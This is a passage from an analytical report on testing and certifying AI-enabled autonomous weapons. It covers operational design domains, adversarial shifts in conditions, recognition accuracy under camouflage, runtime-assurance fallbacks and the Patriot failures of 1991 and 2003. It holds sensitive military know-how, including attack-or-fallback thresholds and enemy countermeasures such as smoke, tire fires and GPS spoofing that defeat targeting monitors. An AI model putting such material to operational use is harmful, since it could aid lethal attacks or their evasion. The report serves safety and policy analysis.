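Sparrow and colleagues also argue that an autonomous system has so many possible states that nobody can test "even a representative sample" of them. A state includes the system's current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the actions open to it. They add that testers are unlikely to know how often each state will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary".

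The second argument is stronger, because the trials have to come from the same mix of states as future use, and in war the enemy helps choose that mix. A large number of states does not by itself prevent sampling. A pollster can learn a lot about 200 million voters by interviewing a thousand, and 3,000 clean trials give the same bound on the failure rate whether a million states are possible or a trillion.

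Sparrow and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that plan and choose actions as well as perceive. A frozen perception model is simpler, but it could still receive too many different camera images to list. Sparrow and colleagues say testers can use existing methods for systems that decide by simple thresholds or combine a few sensors. For others, they recommend searching for the situations in which a system fails and combining all available evidence in an assurance argument. Armies already take a similar approach to explosives, fielding them after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing.

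### Failing without leaving the domain

An enemy can also cause failures that no domain monitor would detect. Suppose the drone's ODD allows smoke, and smoke obscures the target in 1% of the test cases. The model errs in 30% of those cases and in 0.1% of all others. Its average error rate is

$$0.01 \times 30\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.4\%.$$

If the authority allows 0.5%, the drone passes. The enemy then notices that smoke works and uses it in half of all encounters. The error rate becomes

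$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 0.1\% \approx 15\%.$$

That is almost 38 times the tested rate, even though every encounter is inside the ODD and the model has not changed. The arithmetic is the same as for the drone's snowy winter, but an adversary can make conditions more frequent because the model performs badly in them.

There is a limit to how much a changed mix can raise the risk. Let $p_c$ be the share of condition $c$ in the tests, $p'_c$ its share in the war, and $r_c$ the error rate in that condition. If no condition becomes more than $k$ times as frequent as in testing, then $p'_c \le k\,p_c$ for every condition, and

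$$R' = \sum_c p'_c\, r_c \;\le\; k \sum_c p_c\, r_c = kR.$$

The risk therefore rises at most $k$-fold. In the example, smoke becomes 50 times as frequent, so the bound is 50 × 0.4% = 20%, above the actual figure of 15%. The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which conditions cause the errors, but it can greatly weaken what a developer can claim. After 3,000 error-free trials, a developer can claim an error rate below 0.1%, but after a fifty-fold shift could claim only a rate below 5%.

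Records can supply a value of $k$ for natural conditions. If 5% of the tests involve snow, and snow covers the valley for at most 40% of the winter, snow can be at most eight times as frequent as in the tests. Records give no such limit for conditions an enemy controls, but no condition can occur in more than 100% of encounters. A condition that makes up 1% of the tests can therefore become at most 100 times as frequent, and one that makes up 10% at most ten times.

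Testers can therefore reduce $k$ by changing the mix of test conditions. If they divide the tests evenly among ten conditions, $k$ cannot exceed ten. An average error rate of 0.1% in those tests could rise to at most 1%, whichever of the ten conditions the enemy prefers. Testing the drone on equal numbers of smoky and clear cases would have given an average error rate of 15%, and the authority would have rejected the drone or excluded smoke. Conditions that an enemy can create should make up a far larger share of a weapon's tests than they do of peacetime conditions.

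The bound does not cover conditions that never appear in the tests, because any rise from a frequency of zero is infinite in relative terms. It also assumes that the error rate within each condition, $r_c$, stays the same. An enemy who switches to smoke that blocks both heat and ordinary cameras raises $r_c$ without changing how often there is smoke.

### Tests of recognition models

How much harm a changed mix can do depends on how far error rates differ between conditions. Published tests show large differences.

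The best-documented example concerns camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 on vehicles camouflaged with foliage, 60.4 on those with netting, and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface more than its outline.

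The researchers then used an image editor to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. A developer who expects netting can therefore prepare for some of its effect. Training with the artificial camouflage did not improve the average score on multi-spectral covers, which fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although that difference is within the variation between training runs.

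These results are fairly firm for that detector, because the researchers repeated every experiment three times. They are weaker evidence about drones, because the test pictures came from the internet and most were close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the scores do not show how often a drone would mistake a tractor for a tank.

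A much-repeated example from the US Air Force is less well supported. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that was first given data showing one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then data from a different sensor showing several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

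The 90% was the program's confidence, not a measured accuracy. The account comes from one official's spoken remarks, which did not say how many pictures were used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two tests. The account suggests that a monitor based on the program's confidence would have been useless. But it is weak evidence against written domains, because an ODD that specified the sensor and the viewing angle would have excluded the second test.

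Pentagon figures also show a large drop in accuracy for Maven, an American system that finds targets in imagery and other data. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures became public through a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they are secondhand, and newer versions of Maven may do better.

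Changing the sensor can remove some conditions from the list. Imaging radar works at night and through smoke, but its images depend heavily on the viewing angle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) tests recognition on radar images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, under changes in viewing angle, noise, scene, obstructions, and details such as fuel containers fixed to a vehicle. These variables could serve as a first draft of an ODD. But *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists unseen imaging conditions and jamming among the challenges for such systems.

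Mine-hunting is a more encouraging precedent. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, report that object recognition in sonar images gets rapidly worse over difficult seabed. One of their remedies is to measure the difficulty of a stretch of seabed by how well a recognition program performs on it. An operational design domain could then use a measured difficulty as its limit, which is more precise than a word such as "rocky". This suits the seabed because it changes slowly and a vehicle can survey it before anyone relies on the results.

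### Field reports from Ukraine

Most of the impressive figures from Ukraine concern tracking, which is an easier task than recognition. A pilot selects an object on the screen, and software keeps the drone aimed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS credits this kind of autonomous navigation with raising the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, a company that makes camera modules for drones reported a similar rise for one brigade, from 20% to 80%, though it called the figure preliminary and has a product to sell. Neither figure measures how often software picks the right object when no pilot has chosen one.

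Recognition range has also improved. CSIS puts the typical range in combat at 1 km, up from 300 m, with 2 km possible in the best conditions. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian-language news service, said the software can mark a target a kilometer away that the operator may not see.

Other users and developers describe serious limits. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Heorhii Volkov, who commands the unit in the CEPA article, said trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. Technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. At a demonstration that the Kyiv Independent attended, a drone flew off course for about 20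 minutes after light rain blurred its camera, although it later found its target.

These accounts agree about clutter and camouflage, and some come from people who would benefit if the technology looked better. But they are anecdotes without counts of attempts, and "less than half" describes only one kind of error, in which the software misses a camouflaged tank and the mission fails. They include little about the more dangerous kind, in which the software marks a tractor as a tank and a farmer may die, and none gives a rate for it.

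Reports from 2026 suggest that drones are gaining authority, but they don't show how accurate the drones are. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian test in which drones reportedly selected and attacked targets without human oversight. The claim comes from one drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. An adviser to Ukraine's president said Russia is ahead in AI-guided drones and used them against gas stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

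### Limits that an army can set for itself

Defenders of bounded approvals can accept most of this and still argue that a certificate has to cover only the conditions in which the army will use the weapon, not the whole war. An army cannot limit what the enemy does, but it can limit where and for how long the drone operates, which types of target it may attack, and how clear its images must be before it acts.

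Ordinary munitions already have such limits, often called employment envelopes. A missile has a minimum and a maximum range, and a laser-guided bomb needs a clear path between the laser spot and its seeker. Armies use these bombs even though smoke can block that path. The comparison with drones is fair for accuracy but weaker for identification. A bomb that loses the laser usually lands near a target that a person chose, whereas a drone that mistakes a tractor for a target may fly accurately to it even if the nearest military vehicle is 2 km away. The drone's envelope therefore has to account for everything it might confuse with a target, as well as how far it can fly.

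Limits on area and duration are the easiest to enforce, but they depend on someone having checked the area. On February 28, 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times cites preliminary findings that the military had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The missile seems to have hit the coordinates it was given, so this kind of error can happen without a recognition model failing. An approval that limits a weapon to a surveyed area should therefore state how old the survey may be.

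Limiting the type of target helps when civilians own nothing similar. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank, but many look like a military truck. The limit does not ensure that the target belongs to the enemy, however. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Russia and Ukraine also use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two drones examine the same vehicle while jamming blocks their communications. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. An army could avoid this problem by using the drones only well behind enemy lines, which adds another limit on area.

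Limits on picture quality are attractive because the developer doesn't have to list everything that can degrade a picture. A minimum contrast excludes any picture with too little contrast, whether the cause is thick smoke, fog, dust, a dirty lens or something nobody thought of. The developer can also require the target to have a minimum size in the picture. With the runway camera's lens, whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, a truck 6 m long appears 12 pixels long from 1 km away and 40 from 300 m. If the model needs 40 pixels to be reliable, the drone may act only on trucks of that length within 300 m.

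In the smoke example, a contrast limit would reduce the errors. If the enemy still uses smoke in half of all encounters, and the monitor detects it and stops the attack in 90% of those, the drone attacks the wrong object in about 1.6% of all encounters, down from 15%. But it also calls off the attack in 45% of all encounters, which may suit an enemy who wants to protect its vehicles.

Camouflage is the main weakness of this approach. The vehicles in Stein and colleagues' pictures were close and clearly visible, so most of the pictures would probably have passed a limit on size or contrast, yet the detector's score still fell by 30 points. A good decoy or a tractor in bright sun also gives a sharp, high-contrast picture, so it could pass the same limit.

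### Four settings compared

The table compares four uses of a weapon that has to work without an operator.

| | Ship defense against missiles | Strikes on radars | Vehicles on open ground | Urban fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Low at sea, higher near coasts | Moderate, from other transmitters | Moderate, from trees, puddles, wrecks and farm machinery | Very high |
| Civilians | Few, mainly aircraft and boats | People near the radar, and civilian radars | Farmers and travelers | Many, close to any target |
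| Enemy's freedom to alter the scene | Small, since the missile has to reach the ship | Medium: can switch off, move or add decoys | Large: camouflage, smoke and decoys | Very large |
| Measurability | High: speed, height and course | High for the signal, low for its surroundings | Medium: size, heat and location, but not identity | Low |
| Duration | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a missile, hours for a loitering drone | Minutes to hours | Often hours |

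A tight domain is most plausible for ship defense. A rule might allow fire only at objects that fly faster than 250 m/s, below 50 m, on a course that passes within 500 m of the ship. This would exclude airliners, which may fly that fast but not that low. Sparrow and colleagues think existing methods are enough to test this kind of system, which uses only a few numbers from a radar. If the defense includes a learned model, having so few inputs may also make formal proof possible. The exposure is also brief, since a missile that appears 25 km away and flies at 300 m/s arrives in 83 seconds.

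The rule becomes less safe as the army widens it. Many attack drones fly at about 50 m/s, no faster than a light aircraft, so a defense against them needs other ways to recognize civilian planes. Friendly aircraft are also at risk. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system identified radar-attacking missiles by their flight measurements, and its criteria were broad enough that it classified the jet as one.

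A developer can limit a radar-homing missile to signals with a known frequency and pulse pattern. An enemy can escape by switching the radar off, but then the radar no longer guides air defenses, which is much of what the attacker wanted. The signal doesn't show who is nearby, and an enemy can put a transmitter on the roof of a hospital. A missile that loses its signal can also end up far from its target. In April 1999, a NATO anti-radar missile meant for Yugoslav air defenses hit a house near Sofia, in neighboring Bulgaria. A tight domain is plausible for short flights against military types of radar in a recently surveyed area, but much less plausible for a drone that circles for hours, waiting for any radar to switch on.

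**Vehicles on open ground.** A tight domain is plausible only for a small part of this use, such as attacks on tanks advancing by day across land that civilians have left. Matviyuk likewise considers autonomous targeting effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Such targets have become rare in the part of the Ukrainian front that CEPA describes, where armored columns seldom come within 6 or 7 km of the line of battle and infantry often moves in groups of two or three. An enemy losing vehicles to these drones will try to expose even fewer of them.

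No operational design domain based on current evidence seems tight enough for a weapon that selects people or vehicles in a city. Walls and parked cars hide targets and create new ones, and civilians are always near. The most important task is telling soldiers from civilians, which Bondar considered unsolved.

Narrowing the target type doesn't solve the problem, as a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia shows. On July 6, 2026, a drone with an experimental targeting system exploded near a gas station and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its developers had trained it to recognize propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building. Recognizing the tank correctly would not have prevented this failure, since the drone also had to steer through a city, nor would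 it have made a gas station a lawful target. The account comes from a New York Times article based on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage, so the deaths are well established but the details of the software are less certain.

### The cost in military usefulness

Each limit makes the drone safer but less useful. Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s and can recognize trucks up to 1 km away on either side. It can search a 5 by 5 km box in about ten minutes. If the domain lets it act only on trucks within 300 m, the same search takes about 35 minutes. If the commander also limits the flight to 20 minutes, the drone can cover less than 60% of the box.

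Limits on conditions multiply. With invented figures, suppose that half of the enemy's vehicles move in daylight, 80% of them in clear weather, half over open ground, and 40% without camouflage. If these are independent, the share that satisfies all four limits is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 8\%.$$

The drone could attack about one vehicle in twelve. It would still have some military value, because an enemy forced to move at night, under netting and through woods will move more slowly. But a commander who sees the other eleven pass will be tempted to ignore the limits, especially if the drone would probably hit most of them.

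An army can recover much of the lost usefulness by applying the tight domain only when the drone has no operator. While the link works, a person can approve targets outside the domain, including camouflaged vehicles that the software identifies with low confidence. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke with Air Force Times said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. Relying on an operator helps least under heavy jamming, when the link is most likely to fail and armies most want autonomous drones.

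## What should a weapon do when it leaves its domain without a link to an operator?

A weapon that leaves its domain without a link to an operator should usually stop choosing targets. A driverless car can usually stop and wait for hours, but a munition in flight will come down when its motor stops or its energy runs out. Every fallback therefore brings an explosive down somewhere, and people have to plan for that before launch.

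In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) look for fallbacks that end in a state the system can hold indefinitely without breaking a limit. Cars and vertical-takeoff aircraft can come to rest in a safe place. An airplane can fly in a circle, but only while its fuel lasts. A one-way attack drone with ten minutes of battery left can also circle, but it still needs a safe way to end its flight before the battery runs out.

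### Five ways to end a flight

| Fallback | What it needs | Whom it endangers | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort and return | Energy for the trip home, a position estimate and a safe landing | The launch crew and people under the route | Much shorter range |
| Loiter | Energy and a position estimate | People below when the energy runs out | Delay and exposure to enemy fire |
| Disarm or self-destruct | A reliable fuze | People under the wreckage and anyone who finds a dud | The munition |
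| Dive into a preselected area | An empty area within reach, a recent survey and an accurate position | Anyone who has entered the area since the survey | The munition and the survey work |
| Continue in a reduced mode | Evidence for that mode in the new conditions | People near the remaining targets | Smallest of the five |

Returning saves the drone but halves how far it can go. A drone that flies at 20 m/s for 40 minutes covers 48 km, so it can go no farther than 24 km if it must always be able to return. An enemy may also follow it back to the crew that launched it.

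Loitering makes sense when the condition that took the drone out of its domain will probably pass, as smoke often does. The drone needs to know its position while it loiters, because a 10 m/s wind will carry it 6 km in ten minutes if it circles without correcting for drift.

Disarming removes only part of the danger. A 10 kg drone falling at 40 m/s hits with the energy of an 80 kg weight dropped from 10 m, and the explosive is still inside. Self-destruct mechanisms also fail. The international rules on mines, amended in 1996, allow up to 10% of antipersonnel mines scattered from a distance to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also require a backup, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army launched 40 munitions a day, half of them aborted, and self-destruct failed in 10% of those, it would leave behind two unexploded munitions every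 day.

Diving into an empty field avoids most of these problems if the field is still empty and the drone can find it. If jamming has made the position estimate wrong by 400 m, the drone will miss a field 200 m across.

The reduced mode is the most tempting option and the easiest to misuse. A drone might stop searching for vehicles and fly to fixed coordinates that a person chose before launch, or it might switch from a camera to a heat sensor when it flies into smoke. Each mode needs its own domain and tests, so switching to the heat sensor helps only if the developer has tested that sensor in smoke.

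The US Department of Defense directive does not specify how a weapon should end an engagement, but it requires reviewers to verify before development that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets". A fallback can create such risks, so reviewers should examine where aborted munitions land as well as what the weapon attacks.

The best fallback changes during the flight. Far from the target, the drone may have enough energy to return. Later it may be able to reach only a surveyed field. A drone that dives at 50 m/s from 300 m hits in six seconds, and near the end it can do little except shift the point of impact. The developer therefore has to rank the fallbacks in order of preference and test each switch between them.

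### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance is a way to ensure that a fallback begins in time. A simple backup controller takes over when a monitor detects that the system is about to cross a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement under the name Simplex. In an aircraft, the primary controller, which may be a neural network, normally does the flying, while the backup can perform one or a few simple maneuvers. The monitor compares the aircraft's state with the limits, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

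The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to keep it from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the primary controller in this case, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the method works the same way with any primary controller.

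This independence suits frozen models because engineers do not have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup again when a new release replaces the primary model. Hobbs and colleagues add that the method is meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, so developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, sets out this architecture and allows for several backup maneuvers, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid a no-fly zone. The switch then needs an order of priority among them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so it may cross a geographic boundary to avoid the ground. For an armed drone next to a village, hitting the ground might be better than crossing the boundary.

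The backup does not always need to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification with checks during operation. In designs of this type, the aircraft always keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to produce a new safe one. One of the paper's case studies uses neural networks to prevent collisions within groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

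### How early the switch must happen

A system can still be within a limit when it is already too late to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still keep the system within the limit.

Suppose the drone must stay inside a box on the map, flies at $v$ = 40 m/s and can bank at an angle $\varphi$ of 45 degrees. With $g$ for gravity, its turning radius is

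$$R = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\varphi} = \frac{40^2}{9.81 \times 1} \approx 163 \text{ m}.$$

If the drone flies straight at the boundary, it needs one radius of room to turn away. It also covers some distance while the monitor and the controls react, and its position estimate may be wrong. With a reaction time $t$ of 1.5 seconds and a position error $e$ of up to 30 m, the switch must happen at a distance of

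$$D = e + vt + R = 30 + 60 + 163 = 253 \text{ m}.$$

That is about six seconds before the drone would reach the line. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a planning tool for drone operators, likewise adds allowances for position errors and the distance flown during the reaction time.

| Case | Position error | Reaction distance | Turning radius | Switch distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
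| 40 m/s, GPS working | 30 m | 60 m | 163 m | 253 m |
| 80 m/s, GPS working | 30 m | 120 m | 652 m | 802 m |
| 40 m/s, after 20 minutes without GPS | 430 m | 60 m | 163 m | 653 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. The last row assumes that the position estimate drifts by 20 m a minute while GPS is jammed. In a box of 5 by 5 km, a margin of 253 m leaves the drone roughly 20 of the 25 km² to fly freely in any direction, and a margin of 653 m leaves about 14 km².

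The room a drone needs to turn back also depends on its direction of flight. A drone that approaches the boundary at an angle of 30 degrees and turns away from it needs only 13% of its turning radius. Hobbs and colleagues also work through the case of a vehicle whose backup can turn only one way. That vehicle needs two full radii if it is flying parallel to the boundary and has to turn toward it. A backup that can choose its direction is slightly harder to verify but leaves more of the box usable.

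Switching to the fallback too early also causes problems. The developers of the F-16 system ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". They asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to define a nuisance as any automatic recovery that starts with 1.5 seconds or more to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Soldiers whose drones keep aborting for no visible reason may likewise look for a way to disable the fallback.

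### Why the method does not settle what is a lawful target

Runtime assurance works for a geographic boundary because the drone can measure its distance from the line and calculate how much room it needs to avoid crossing it. The drone can't measure a similar distance between a lawful target and an unlawful one. A perception model can label a tractor "tractor" in one picture and "truck" in the next, with no intermediate stage at which a monitor could detect the approaching error. The label also omits legally relevant facts, such as whether a truck is carrying wounded soldiers.

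The method also requires a simple component that can check the complex one, and engineers have no short, verified program that can distinguish a military truck from a farm truck.

Work on cars shows how far the method extends to perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that adds a verified obstacle detector to a learned driving system. It uses a laser scanner and guarantees detection of any obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies

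$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller to be certain of detection, and engineers can use the rule to calculate a safe top speed. The detector checks whether something is there and never what it is. Its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues let the learned system replan within the verified limits before the car stops, which reduces unnecessary stops. Their guarantee assumes that the safety software is itself operating within its stated limits, so the backup has a domain too.

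A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, but a weapon has to identify its target before it attacks. The weapon's closest equivalent to a full stop is to withhold the attack. This is easy to do, but it is hard to know when to do it. Simple rules, such as forbidding attacks outside the box or on objects shorter than 4 m, can prevent some mistakes, but these two would still allow an attack on a tractor with a trailer inside the box.

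*Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a US Navy thesis, proposes a similar division of labor for military vehicles that operate beyond reliable communication. It recommends writing "negative requirements", which state what a system must never do, and enforcing them in a separate software component that stays the same when the mission software changes. The proposal is based on literature and case analyses, not tests of a working system. It should work well for requirements like "never leave the box". But to enforce "never attack a civilian vehicle", the separate component would need its own way of recognizing civilian vehicles, or it would repeat the mission software's mistakes.

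### When an enemy triggers the fallback

A reliable fallback gives the enemy a new way to defend itself. If a drone's domain excludes smoke and the drone aborts whenever it detects any, the enemy can protect a truck by setting fire to a few tires. If the drone attacks anyway, it is operating in conditions nobody has certified it for. Jamming GPS or shining a bright light into the camera creates the same dilemma.

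The fallback determines how much the enemy gains. If burning tires make a drone destroy itself, the army loses the drone, but if they make it circle for ten minutes, the army loses only time, unless the enemy has enough tires to outlast the battery. An enemy can also exploit the fallback itself. A false GPS signal could make a drone mistake a village for its "preselected empty field". Before it dives, a drone should therefore check its position in a second way, such as by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

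A formula shows what the choice between attack and fallback depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a valid target, $V$ the value of hitting a valid target, $H$ the harm of hitting a wrong one, and $F$ the harm that the fallback is expected to do. Attacking has an expected value of $pV - (1-p)H$, and the fallback has a value of $-F$. Attacking is better only if

$$p > \frac{H - F}{H + V}.$$

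With invented values:

| Situation | $V$ | $H$ | $F$ | Attack only if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hunting trucks, empty field within reach | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 93% |
| Same drone, only a town within reach | 1 | 20 | 5 | 71% |
| Interceptor defending a ship's crew | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 49% |

The threshold is much lower for the interceptor because the crew may die if it doesn't fire. The second row is disturbing because a dangerous fallback appears to strengthen the case for the drone to attack. The sensible response is to give the drone a safer fallback before launch, or not to launch it.

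The quantity $p$ is the hardest to find because few developers test outside the domain. To show that $p$ exceeds 93%, a developer would need about 41 tests in smoke without an error. But a developer with that evidence could define a separate emergency domain that includes smoke and has a looser error limit, and the certificate would then cover an attack in smoke. If the developer lacks that evidence, the drone should use its fallback.

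The formula also lets military value offset harm to civilians, which the law permits only within limits. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The calculation can therefore provide a reason not to attack, but a favorable result cannot make an attack lawful.

An enemy who provokes exits changes the average result. As in the earlier smoke example, suppose smoke appears in half of all encounters and the drone would choose the wrong object in 30% of those. Assume that it makes no errors in clear air, and take the values from the first row. If it attacks in every case, the average value per flight is

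$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 20) = -2.15.$$

If the drone uses the fallback in smoke, its average value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The enemy has removed three-quarters of the drone's value by burning tires, but the army still does far better than it would if the drone attacked in smoke. If smoke appears in more than two-thirds of encounters, even a drone with the fallback does more harm than good, and the commander should keep it on the ground.

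The developer can make provoked exits less effective by testing in conditions that an enemy can easily create and including as many of them as possible in the domain. Letting the drone look again after a few minutes also helps. Neither measure removes the dilemma, because the enemy can look for another excluded condition.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

Two cases involving the American Patriot air-defense system show what can happen when fixed software operates outside the conditions its designers assumed. Both involved human crews, and the software was conventional code with no learned model.

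GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the US Congress's auditing agency, explains the first. The designers expected the Patriot to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay at one location for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army generally kept the batteries in fixed positions and used them against Iraqi Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

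The system's clock counted tenths of a second from startup. Converting the count for use in calculations lost a little precision, and the error grew with running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. An error of 0.34 seconds shifted the area where the radar looked for a Scud by 687 m.

On February 11, 1991, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after the system had run for eight hours. The system would lose its target at a 50% shift, which it would reach after about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. According to GAO, Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users did not run the system for so long. They released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

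On February 25, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. GAO found out why the battery did not fire, but nobody can know whether its missiles would have stopped the Scud.

A written limit of, say, 8 hours of continuous running time would have covered this condition, and monitoring it would have required only a timer. The fallback was also quick, since a restart reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. A battery cannot track missiles while it restarts, but crews could have taken turns restarting. The case also shows that a domain has to include the state of the equipment as well as the weather and the enemy.

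### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, which had failed to fire at Dhahran, fired at allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found a chain of causes for the loss of one of them, a Tornado jet. The jet met the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile as it descended toward its base in Kuwait. Those criteria were broad because they covered radar-attacking missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

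Other protections also failed. Allied aircraft carried a device that identified them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado's device had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could also have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had about one minute to decide and had learned to trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

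The American inquiry found that the crew followed existing procedures when they fired, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Those procedures were based on the assumptions that friendly aircraft would identify themselves and that the software could recognize a missile.

On April 2, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the summary took more than 20 months to be released.

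The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was "a poor match" for the 2003 Iraq war. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two wrongful engagements.

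Training had the same bias as the software. According to a 2003 Army briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in following other aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The board recommended more operator control. A munition without a link cannot have operator control, so it would need stricter rules for firing when its information is poor. Such rules add risk for a battery that may itself be under attack. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among allied forces.

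### Whether to allow use outside the certificate

Commanders have a serious argument for being allowed to use a weapon outside its certificate. Nobody had used the Patriot against Scuds before 1991, and a rule that permitted only proven uses might have left troops and cities without it. The Department of Defense makes a similar point when it defines failure, noting that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". On this view, commanders who understand the danger should be free to accept it if they expect greater losses from doing nothing. F-16 pilots can make such judgments about their ground-avoidance system, choosing a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying or turning the system off.

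The opposing argument is that a certificate protects little if a commander can waive it under pressure, because that is when people most want to exceed its limits. Each successful use outside the domain also makes the next one seem normal, although a few successes are weak evidence about the failure rate. The person who accepts the risk may also not be the one who bears it. An F-16 pilot who turns off the system mainly risks their own life, but a commander who sends a drone into untested conditions may endanger civilians.

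The Patriot cases weaken the first argument more than the second. Knowingly accepting a risk requires some idea of its size. At Dhahran, the users had received a warning that gave no number. The Tornado's crew did not know their identification device was broken, and the Patriot crew did not know a friendly jet was missing from their picture of the airspace. A commander can reasonably accept a measured risk to save soldiers under attack, but the case for accepting a risk is much weaker when nobody has measured it and it falls on civilians.

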